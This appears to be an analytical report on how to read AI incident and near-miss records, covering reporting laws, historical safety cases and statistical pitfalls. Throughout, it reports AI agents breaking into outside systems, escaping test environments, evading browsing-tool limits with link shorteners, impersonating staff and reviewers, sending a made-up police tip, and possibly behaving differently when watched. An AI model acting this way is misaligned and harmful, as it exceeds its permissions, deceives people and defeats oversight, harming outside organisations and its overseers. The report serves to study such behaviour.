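| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Providers of the most capable models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Serious incidents, which under the code of practice include serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; under the code, from 2 to 15 days |
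| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if it materially increases such a risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The code of practice is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them.

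California keeps individual reports confidential and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. In the EU, companies report to the authorities and not to the public.

### A serious incident below the threshold

Mandatory reporting thresholds can miss incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

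The wording of the laws helps explain the difference. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it results in death or injury, and there is no sign of either. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them, whether or not anyone is hurt.

California's register therefore contains almost no information about break-ins that injure nobody. Anthropic's four break-ins probably fell below the reporting threshold too, since nobody is known to have been hurt in them. A developer could truthfully state that it had never had a reportable incident in California, but that would be almost no evidence about break-ins. It would be stronger evidence about incidents in which an out-of-control model killed someone, provided the developer could recognise its model's part in the death.

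GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies that AI agents had breached. None became public through a mandatory report, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

### Two older registers

Cars and medical devices have had mandatory reporting for longer, and their registers show what can go wrong even when the threshold is lower.

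Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on shortly before the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars send data to their maker automatically after a crash. Makers of other cars may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

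In roughly the first ten months of reporting, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273, Honda for 90 and Subaru for 10. Tesla's cars send back detailed data, and many of their owners used the system, so Tesla had more crashes to learn of and was more likely to learn of each one. NHTSA cautioned against using the figures to compare manufacturers. If two makers each had 100 such crashes, but one learned of 90% and the other of 10%, the register would show 90 crashes for the first and 10 for the second. The second would seem nine times as safe only because it learned of fewer of its crashes.

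Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and individual doctors can choose whether to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports for about 950 devices with AI functions that reached the market between 2010 and 2023. It found that a handful of devices accounted for most of the reports, and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices.

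The reporting form suits a device that breaks. Software that reads chest scans, however, might gradually become less accurate because a hospital has bought a new scanner. It would miss somewhat more tumours than before but still work as designed on any given day, so a doctor who learns months later that a patient has cancer would have little reason to file a malfunction report. Most of the 950 devices may well be safe, but the lack of reports about them doesn't establish this, because the register is unlikely to pick up such a slow decline.

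### Proposals for broader duties

Two of GovAI's seven recommendations would widen what companies have to report. One would add near misses, and the other would add incidents during training, testing or internal use. The latter would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which originated in a test.

GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular AI agent and rules on which data developers must keep, both of which would help people recognise and trace incidents. Better attribution might have helped with the malicious PyPI package, which outsiders took for ordinary malware. The remaining proposals are independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, follow-up to ensure developers fix the problem and share the lessons, and a trial of "safe harbor" rules, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

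In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* covered a proposal from the nonprofit Future Society for a US federal database to which companies could report AI incidents.

Broader reporting duties are expensive because someone has to investigate each event, establish what the model did and have a lawyer check the report. A company like OpenAI can afford this more easily than a start-up with ten employees. Regulators sometimes loosen the rules for this reason. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, partly to reduce the burden on companies, and gave them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes.

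Too many reports can also hide the important ones. The FDA receives more than two million reports about medical devices a year. AI could produce even more, because software can flag events far faster than people can read them. If a law had required a report for every transcript flagged in the first pass of Anthropic's September search, the regulator would have received 9.2 million reports for four known incidents.

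The objection about legal exposure is the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on the register. A report may become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company has a reason to describe an event vaguely or decide that it falls below the threshold. It may also have a reason not to look for incidents. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that reads every transcript will find more to report than one that reads a small sample. If the public, the courts or the regulator then treat the first developer as more dangerous, the law will have given the second an advantage for monitoring less.

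Safe harbor rules could reduce that incentive, but if they are too generous, a company that harmed someone could escape responsibility by reporting the harm promptly. A narrower version might protect companies from fines based on what they report but leave victims free to sue. Requiring developers to keep data would also help, because a later investigator could find what the developer had not looked for.

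Cost and noise are easier to deal with. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers the roles of mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A regulator could ask for individual reports on serious events and only a quarterly total for minor ones, accompanied by the number of exposures and a description of how the developer had searched. That would cost less than thousands of separate reports and would supply estimates of n and q that no AI register now provides.

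Any broader reporting duty will also sharply increase the number of reports when it takes effect. If California lowered its threshold, it would probably go from few or no reports to many in the first year, and those figures would not be comparable with earlier ones.

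## How to read near misses

GovAI would like AI developers to report both incidents and near misses, as other industries have done for decades. Near misses happen more often than accidents and may have the same causes. A developer with no incidents in a year may still have hundreds of cases to study in which a safeguard stopped a dangerous action or luck made it harmless.

An accident can repeat an earlier near miss almost exactly. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's.

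Safety researchers disagree about how often near misses are this informative.

### Heinrich's ratio

The idea that small events predict large ones comes mainly from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers still draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

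If the ratio were reliable, it would solve the problem of small numbers. A factory with one major injury a year would have about 300 harmless accidents a year, or 25 a month. If a new machine guard halved both, managers would notice the drop in harmless accidents within a few months, but they would need decades to detect the drop in major injuries from one a year to one every two years.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, criticised the ratio in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Nobody can check it, because Heinrich's files no longer exist, and Heinrich changed his description of what the 330 accidents had in common between editions. Manuele also cited insurance data that contradict the usual inference. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of US workers' compensation claims fell 34% for claims under $2,000 but only 7% for claims above $50,000. If serious injuries were a fixed share of all injuries,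 both would have fallen by about the same percentage.

Heinrich's own phrase "of the same kind" contains the condition that matters. For one kind of incident,

incident rate = rate of dangerous events × chance that such an event causes harm

Near misses are evidence about the first factor. They predict incidents only if the near misses and the incidents begin on the same causal path and the second factor stays fairly steady. Suppose the email assistant's owner has caught 300 unapproved discount offers at the confirmation screen. This is good evidence that the assistant will sooner or later send one to a customer, because the offer that gets through will start the same way as the 300 that didn't. It is poor evidence about whether the assistant would obey instructions hidden in an incoming message and forward the payroll file to a thief, because that would involve an attacker, a different error,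 and perhaps no confirmation screen.

To judge whether two events share a path, an assessor needs to know what caused each. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes into three groups: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and its own errors in observation or decisions. To identify these causes, investigators would need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public databases usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's written reasoning. So an outsider who reads that two agents each submitted a form without permission often can't tell whether the same fault caused both.

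### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a processing unit and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack, which released it into the open air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The refinery's injury rate, the usual measure of safety, was the lowest in its history in 2004, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. In 2007, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker reported that BP had mistaken improving injury rates at its US refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

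Injury rates at a refinery mostly reflect slips, falls, cuts and strains. Handrails and gloves prevent those injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overfilling. BP could have halved its injury rate without making an explosion any less likely.

The refinery had a good injury record but a bad record for loss of containment, which was better evidence of the risk of a disaster. The Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable material in eight serious events over the previous decade, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most start-ups. These near misses were on the same causal path as the disaster, and BP had not properly investigated them.

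An AI developer could make BP's mistake by counting the failures that are easiest to count. A lower rate of rude or incorrect answers is good for customers, but it provides almost no evidence about whether an agent will attack another company's servers when it can't finish a task.

### How much of an injury rate is chance

Even where small events share causes with large ones, a change in their number may be due to chance. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied the total recordable incident rate, which companies use to compare contractors and award bonuses. The rate is the number of work injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Using 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work, the researchers found that 96% to 98% of the variation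 in the rate was random and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths.

It is hard to tell from injury rates which of two companies is safer, mostly because companies have too few injuries. A contractor with five injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 2.3. A second contractor with three injuries over the same number of hours has a rate of 0.6, with an interval from about 0.1 to 1.8. The second contractor's rate is 40% lower, but the difference could easily be luck.

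The same is true for an AI developer whose near misses drop from five in one quarter to three in the next. Near misses are useful for spotting trends only when there are many of them and q stays the same.

### NASA's confidential reports

After the 1974 crash, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that pilots at one airline could warn those at another. It opened in 1976 and has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so people who admit a mistake don't have to report it to the regulator that could punish them.

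NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before they add a report to the public database. Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA finds out about a violation by other means, it won't fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that they:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- sent NASA a report within ten days;
- have had no violation in the previous five years.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so the system deals almost entirely with near misses and hazards.

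These incentives raise q more for some events than for others. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while on a controller's radar has a strong reason to file a report that day, while one who nods off for a minute over the ocean gains much less from reporting it. NASA warns users of the database not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports about it, because the reports are voluntary and some people are more likely to file them than others. The count does give a minimum, since 800 reports of separate events mean that at least 800 happened. NASA considers the most valuable part of the database to be the reporters' descriptions of what happened and why.

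This suggests that AI near-miss reports are more useful for learning how things go wrong than for comparing companies' safety. One detailed report can reveal a dangerous sequence of events that nobody had considered, even if q is unknown.

### Near misses that leave no trace

Comparing two developers by their near misses can put them in the wrong order. Suppose developer A logs every blocked action and rewards staff who report problems, while developer B has no log and relies on complaints:

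| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported | 40 | 2 |
| Reporting probability (q) | 80% | 2% |
| Estimated true number (reports ÷ q) | 50 | 100 |

If both systems had the same number of exposures, dangerous events were twice as common with B. A reader who saw only the first row would think B was twenty times as safe.

The estimate for B is rough, because two reports at a q of 2% are compatible with anything from about 12 to 360 near misses. An assessor therefore can't be confident that B is worse than A. The assessor can safely conclude that A and its regulator can learn a good deal about how A's system fails from its forty reports, while B's two reports reveal very little.

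Some near misses are also easier to see than others within a single company. A safeguard that blocks an action usually logs it automatically, but when luck prevents the harm, often nobody notices. Suppose the email assistant tries to send 120 unapproved offers. The confirmation screen blocks and logs 90 of them. The other 30 go to addresses that no longer exist, and the owner notices and reports only one. Based on the 91 recorded near misses, the screen appears to have stopped 99% of the offers, but it actually stopped 90 of 120, or 75%. The safeguard looks more effective than it is because most of the attempts it missed were never recorded.

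The known incidents involving AI agents are lopsided in a similar way. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists individual cases that an AI agent found by searching public documents, along with two that companies shared anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes with each new model, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described far more cases in enough detail to be included, so these counts don't show that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The report also warns that there might be much more severe incidents that companies had not reported or had not caught.

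Sometimes an unrelated organisation has kept the evidence of a near miss. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts by AI agents, one on a US Department of Education site and one on Canada's national library and archives. Both failed. The researchers used data from urlquery.net and from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive with a page-saving feature that agents had used to send requests to other sites. If the agents had contacted the sites directly, the researchers could not have found the attempts in those archives.

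Other organisations find near misses only once they have a reason to look. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who keeps a list of such cases on his blog, records that the Wikimedia Foundation searched its systems after hearing about attacks elsewhere. It found that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis and tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. The edits seem to have begun in May, but Willison noted the foundation's findings only in October.

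### Near misses that look like successes

People can know the details of a near miss and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged a manager who, under time pressure, had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design problem. Some read that the mission succeeded. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. A third group read that the craft was lost. Although the manager had made the same decision in each version, participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who lost the craft.

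In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain and that driving through it carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

Participants in both groups accepted that the risk was 40%, but those who knew of the earlier storms were more comfortable with it. Taking some comfort from those storms could be reasonable if the 40% figure were only a guess, because each safe drive would then be evidence that the true risk was lower. A rover that really faced a 40% risk in each storm would survive three storms only 22% of the time.

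The description of a near miss also affects how cautiously people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became less cautious after a near miss that read as a disaster avoided, and more cautious after one that read as a disaster that almost happened. A company could truthfully report the same blocked attack either way, writing "no customer was affected" or "one setting stood between the model and the customer database".

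These experiments used hypothetical choices, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan documented a similar pattern in a real organisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. Engineers had first found a ring eroded by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design allowed for no erosion, but the joint had held and the shuttle had returned safely.

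More damage followed on later flights. Each time, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint would still seal and recorded the risk as acceptable. The amount of damage they had already accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but their understanding of what was normal had shifted with each flight. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule.

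On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Because tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went through the whole radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand what was happening.

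The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold might stop the rings from sealing. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings. These near misses had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so on their own they showed no clear pattern. The pattern appeared when the commission later included the undamaged flights. Rings had been damaged on only 3 of the 20 flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or more, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. The air temperature at launch was 36°F.

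### When a stopped event is good news

A developer might object that this is too pessimistic. Complex systems produce errors constantly, and engineers add safeguards to catch them. If a safeguard stops an agent from doing something dangerous, the system as a whole has worked. On this view, 50 blocked actions are 50 successful tests of the safeguard, and counting them against the developer penalizes it for having an effective safeguard.

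The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose that in 10,000 sessions, the email assistant tries 50 times to send an unapproved offer, and the confirmation screen stops every attempt. By the rule of three, up to 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, of such attempts might get past the screen. Attempts occur in 0.5% of sessions, so the upper bound on the incident rate is 6% of 0.5%, or 3 per 10,000 sessions. The bound would be the same for 10,000 clean sessions with no attempts, so the 50 near misses don't change it while the screen stays in place.

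Near misses matter a great deal if the developer plans to remove the screen, because the developer should then expect about 50 incidents per 10,000 sessions. The Doctronic pilot would make a similar change by ending physicians' advance approval of renewals.

The developer can also strengthen its case by testing the safeguard directly. If staff run 1,000 unapproved offers through the screen and it stops them all, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. With attempts in 0.5% of sessions, the bound falls to 1.5 incidents per 100,000 sessions, one-twentieth of the earlier bound. This new bound holds only if the test offers resemble real ones and the owner reads real offers as carefully as the test ones.

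To decide between the two readings, an assessor needs to know what stopped the event and whether it would do so again. A block that the developer designed, tested and logged supports the optimistic reading, while harm avoided only because of a wrong address or an alert stranger supports the pessimistic one. The assessor also needs to know whether the remaining safeguards could fail for the same reason. Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring as a backup, which had seemed reassuring on several earlier shuttle flights, but cold stiffened both rings at once.

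Google relied on the optimistic reading in 2026. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, during tests run by Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's break-ins. According to Willison, Google had known since July but disclosed the break-ins only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said the break-ins hadn't warranted disclosure because the model did not harm the companies and ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

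Gemini's decision to stop is some evidence in its favour. But it stopped only after it had got in, once by guessing passwords until one worked, so these were break-ins, not near misses. The safeguard was also Gemini's own judgement about whether the target was real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 got that judgement wrong when it uploaded a malicious package, believing it was in a simulation. Before relying on Gemini's judgement, an assessor would want to know what share of real targets it recognised across many tests.

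An incident during the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July tests is harder to classify. One agent, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It opened a second account, posed as an independent reviewer who vouched for the code, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. The tests began on 25 July, and according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Scientific American reports that a human maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

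The security team's monitoring was a safeguard that worked, but only after the agent had been dealing with real people. The maintainer's refusal was not part of the test's design, and a less careful maintainer could have let the same attempt spread malicious code to everyone who used the project. Another outsider ran the code to see what it did, which briefly gave the agent access to that person's own test environment. An assessor should therefore credit the institute with detecting the activity, but not with preventing the harm.

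### The reports of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic published a set of cases that it considered much less serious than its four break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
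- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-browsing tool.

Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Some were US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House.

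Journalists supplied some of the missing details. *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, learned from two sources that Claude had submitted 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. Claude also sent a made-up tip about a homicide to Philadelphia authorities. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5 and quotes the tip: "I may have information regarding this case." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

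Some of these cases are incidents rather than near misses. An agent that runs commands on somebody else's server has taken a seriously unauthorised action, even if nothing breaks. The visa applications are closer to near misses, since their main potential harm was to waste officials' time or interfere with real applications, and neither seems to have happened.

Luck or other people's procedures prevented most of the harm. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic designed its tests so that any visa form would arrive incomplete. The police tip was probably easier to dismiss because it was anonymous, but the model could just as well have invented a name, and a detective might then have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist. The link-shortening cases are the clearest evidence against the optimistic reading, because Claude found a way around a safeguard that Anthropic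 did have, the limits on the browsing tool.

The count of 20 may also overstate the number of separate events. If the 19 applications in August came from one faulty test that Anthropic ran repeatedly, they are closer to one event than to 19. But they also show why near misses are worth catching early. If someone had noticed the application in May and fixed its cause, the later ones might not have happened. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing and revised its evaluation process.

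Anthropic chose to publish these cases as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often. OpenAI made a similar commitment in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework released with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports show that a company can detect minor failures and is willing to publish some of them, which lowers m, the chance that events of that kind would never appear in its record. A competitor that has published nothing gives an assessor no such reason for confidence. But companies that do publish still decide which cases to include.

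A near miss can be harder to keep quiet when it involves an outside organisation. In October, agents under test at the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs attacked the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises the accounts both organisations published in November. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist, probed for hidden pages, attempted a standard database attack and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site. Twice, the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back to it.

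Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events and no access to private data. Good security or luck could explain that. If Epoch's site blocked an attack that would have worked on a weaker site, the outcome is somewhat reassuring for Epoch but not for Trajectory, whose next impossible task might send agents to a site with worse defences. Trajectory's own safeguard, the local copy, had failed both times. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave, a cause unrelated to the model that could recur with any model the firm tests.

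No regulator required either account. Neely acknowledges that both organisations had reputational reasons to be open, but he thinks each published mainly because it was certain the other would. If he is right, q for a near miss depends heavily on whether someone outside the company saw it. Epoch had its own site to examine and a reason to write about what it found. If an agent probes an abandoned website or its developer's internal servers, there may be no outside witness, so an assessor should assume a much lower q.

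## Which systems, uses and outcomes the record leaves out

Anthropic could search its logs again because they still existed. Evidence of other failures disappears along with the system or the customer. A business that cancels its subscription after a bad mistake no longer answers the developer's surveys, and a company that closes after an accident stops publishing safety figures. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the surviving cases as typical of all the cases that started.

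### Wald's aircraft

The best-known example is from the Second World War. American bombers came back from missions with more bullet holes in some places than in others, but the planes hit in the most dangerous places had crashed, so nobody could count their holes. The obvious plan, to put armour where most of the holes were, was therefore based only on the planes that had survived.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) collects the wartime memoranda in which the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to account for planes that did not return. In one invented example, 400 planes attack a target and 359 return. Of the planes that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down the 41 that did not, so 160 planes took at least one hit.

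He also assumed that each hit is equally dangerous, however many came before it. If a plane has an 85% chance of surviving each hit, the 68 that returned with one hit are 85% of the 80 planes that took one hit. The 29 that returned with two hits are 85% of 85% of their group, and so on. The groups add up to about 160, as they should, so 85% is the right figure.

The last step is to compare where the holes are with where bullets should have struck. Wald assumed that each part of the plane receives hits in proportion to its area:

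| Part | Share of the plane's area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% (39 hits) | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% (78 hits) | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% (31 hits) | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% (54 hits) | 2% |

The returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, yet a hit on an engine is about eight times as likely to bring the plane down.

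Wald needed to know how many planes had set out and where bullets tend to strike, neither of which he could learn from the returning planes. He suggested estimating where bullets strike from the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. He pointed out that if every hole on the returning planes is in one area, it could be because the enemy never hits the other areas or because hits there are always fatal.

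According to Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour, so they don't support the popular story in which he tells the generals to armour the engines. But his wartime colleague W. Allen Wallis later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes.

### AI systems and customers that drop out

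Because of survivorship bias, the record of AI incidents leaves out models that developers withdrew or never released, customers who left after a failure, and products that shut down.

Suppose 1,000 businesses start using the email assistant in January. During the year it sends damaging unapproved offers at 120 of them, and 100 of those cancel. In December the developer surveys its 900 remaining customers and finds that 20 of them, or 2.2%, have had such an incident. The true figure for the original 1,000 is 12%. A larger or more careful survey of current customers wouldn't correct the error, because most of the affected businesses are no longer customers.

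The developer can correct this by keeping a list of every customer who started, as Wald did with the planes, and asking those who left why. If none of them answers, it can still report that between 20 and 120 of the original 1,000 customers, or 2% to 12%, had an incident.

A company's failure can remove its whole fleet from later figures. In October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Someone who now judges driverless taxis by the companies still carrying passengers will look mainly at Waymo and find an excellent record. That record is the right one for judging Waymo, but it is too favourable for predicting how a new company's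 taxis will perform, because the new company may turn out more like Cruise.

A safety record can also leave out models that the public never uses. Two of Anthropic's four known break-ins involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a record covering only publicly released models would omit those two break-ins.

If a developer holds back every model that behaves alarmingly in testing, the models it releases will have a better record than the full set of models it trains. This is good for users, but assessing Anthropic's argument that its way of training tends to produce models without dangerous goals requires counting every model the method produced, including any that Anthropic held back.

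### Choosing a record because it is clean

Even if no system drops out, somebody has to choose which record to present. Suppose ten developers run similar assistants, and each expects 1.5 incidents a year to become public. The chance that a particular developer has none is e^(−1.5), or 22%. The chance that all ten have at least one is about 0.78^10, or 8%. So there is a 92% chance that at least one developer can advertise a year with no public incidents, although none is safer than the others.

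Suppose an assessor doesn't know whether assistants of this kind are safe. If they are unsafe, each developer averages 1.5 visible incidents a year, and if they are safe, none. If the assessor picks one developer before looking at any records and finds a clean year, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.22, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of safety. If an industry group looks through all ten records and presents a clean one, the ratio is only 1 ÷ 0.92, or 1.1 to 1, because the group had a 92% chance of finding a clean record even if the assistants were unsafe.

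How the group chose its example matters less if the question is whether that one developer is safe and its safety is independent of the others'. In that case, its clean year still favors safety by 4.5 to 1. It is a mistake to use that year as evidence about the other nine developers or the technology in general.

A single company can make the same kind of choice among its own records. If it has three products and tracks four kinds of incident, it has twelve records to choose from. Suppose it expects 1.5 visible incidents a year in each, or 18 altogether, and the incidents are independent. There is then a 95% chance that at least one record shows no incidents for the year. The company could truthfully announce, for example, that its scheduling product had gone a year without a privacy incident.

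Definitions can also leave incidents out of the record, even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet California's reporting threshold, so a record of incidents reportable in the state would not include it.

Any record is clean if it starts just after the last incident. If a system has long averaged 1.5 incidents a year, then at a randomly chosen moment it will have gone eight months without one on average, so "no incidents in the past eight months" is what one would expect if nothing had improved. Starting the count at a product's release can also hide earlier problems, such as the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6.

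The remedy is to choose the products, kinds of incident and dates before anyone sees the results. If someone has already seen them, an assessor can ask for all twelve records instead of one.

### When future use differs from past use

Even a complete record can cover the wrong kind of use. People usually try a new AI system on small tasks first and give it more important ones as they come to trust it. For example, an assistant might run for 100,000 sessions without an incident, including 1,000 in which a mistake could have had serious consequences. The upper bound on the incident rate is 3 per 100,000 for the whole record but 3 per 1,000 for the high-stakes sessions. If customers later use the same, unchanged assistant for high-stakes work half the time, the upper bound on the overall rate becomes 1.5 per 1,000, fifty times the original figure.

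People also tend to check a new system's work closely, then check less as mistakes become rarer. A low rate of harmful errors early on therefore reflects the reviewer's checking as well as the system's reliability. If a reviewer catches 95% of an assistant's errors, one in twenty gets through. If the reviewer then stops checking, every error gets through, and the rate of harmful errors rises twentyfold.

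A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. In 2015, US regulators disclosed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this. An AI model could learn something similar in training, or work it out from what it knows about how companies test models. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is watching, only the sessions in which it believes this count as exposures. If it believes this in one session in a thousand, a million clean sessions include only 1,000 exposures, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in those sessions is 3 per 1,000. If the model is usually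 right about when nobody is watching, q is also lowest in those sessions.

A model can also be wrong about its situation. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real software repository that it treated as part of a simulation. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a model behaves worse only when it thinks nobody is watching, since it may also do so when it thinks the situation is simulated.

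### Carrying evidence over to a changed system

Developers often want to use an old version's record as evidence that a new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of that record developers can keep under the conservative Bayesian method, which uses the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

Take the self-driving car from their earlier example and call it version A. It has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for an assessor who was 90% confident in its design goal to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then replaces A with version B. How far B must drive without a death to support the same conclusion depends on how confident the assessor was, before seeing either version's miles, that B would be no worse than A:

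| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is certain that B is no worse, every mile that A drove counts as if B had driven it. With a 1% doubt, B needs another 19 million miles. With a 20% doubt, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, even with A's record available.

The assessor would not be better off ignoring A, because 69 million miles were enough for A only because the assessor was already 90% confident that A had met its goal. Nobody has offered that kind of evidence about B. The assessor has only 80% confidence that B is no worse than A, which is weaker. If engineers could show directly that B probably met the goal, for example by checking its emergency stopping system again, B would need far fewer miles.

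A very long clean record for A can increase the testing B needs. In the 99% case, the formula requires no further miles for B once A has driven about 93 million without a death, but it requires testing again once A reaches about 14 billion. Cars that only just met the goal would have caused one or two deaths over that distance, so a clean record suggests that A is much better than its goal. A could then be nearly perfect while B is no better than a human driver, and the small initial doubt about B grows large.

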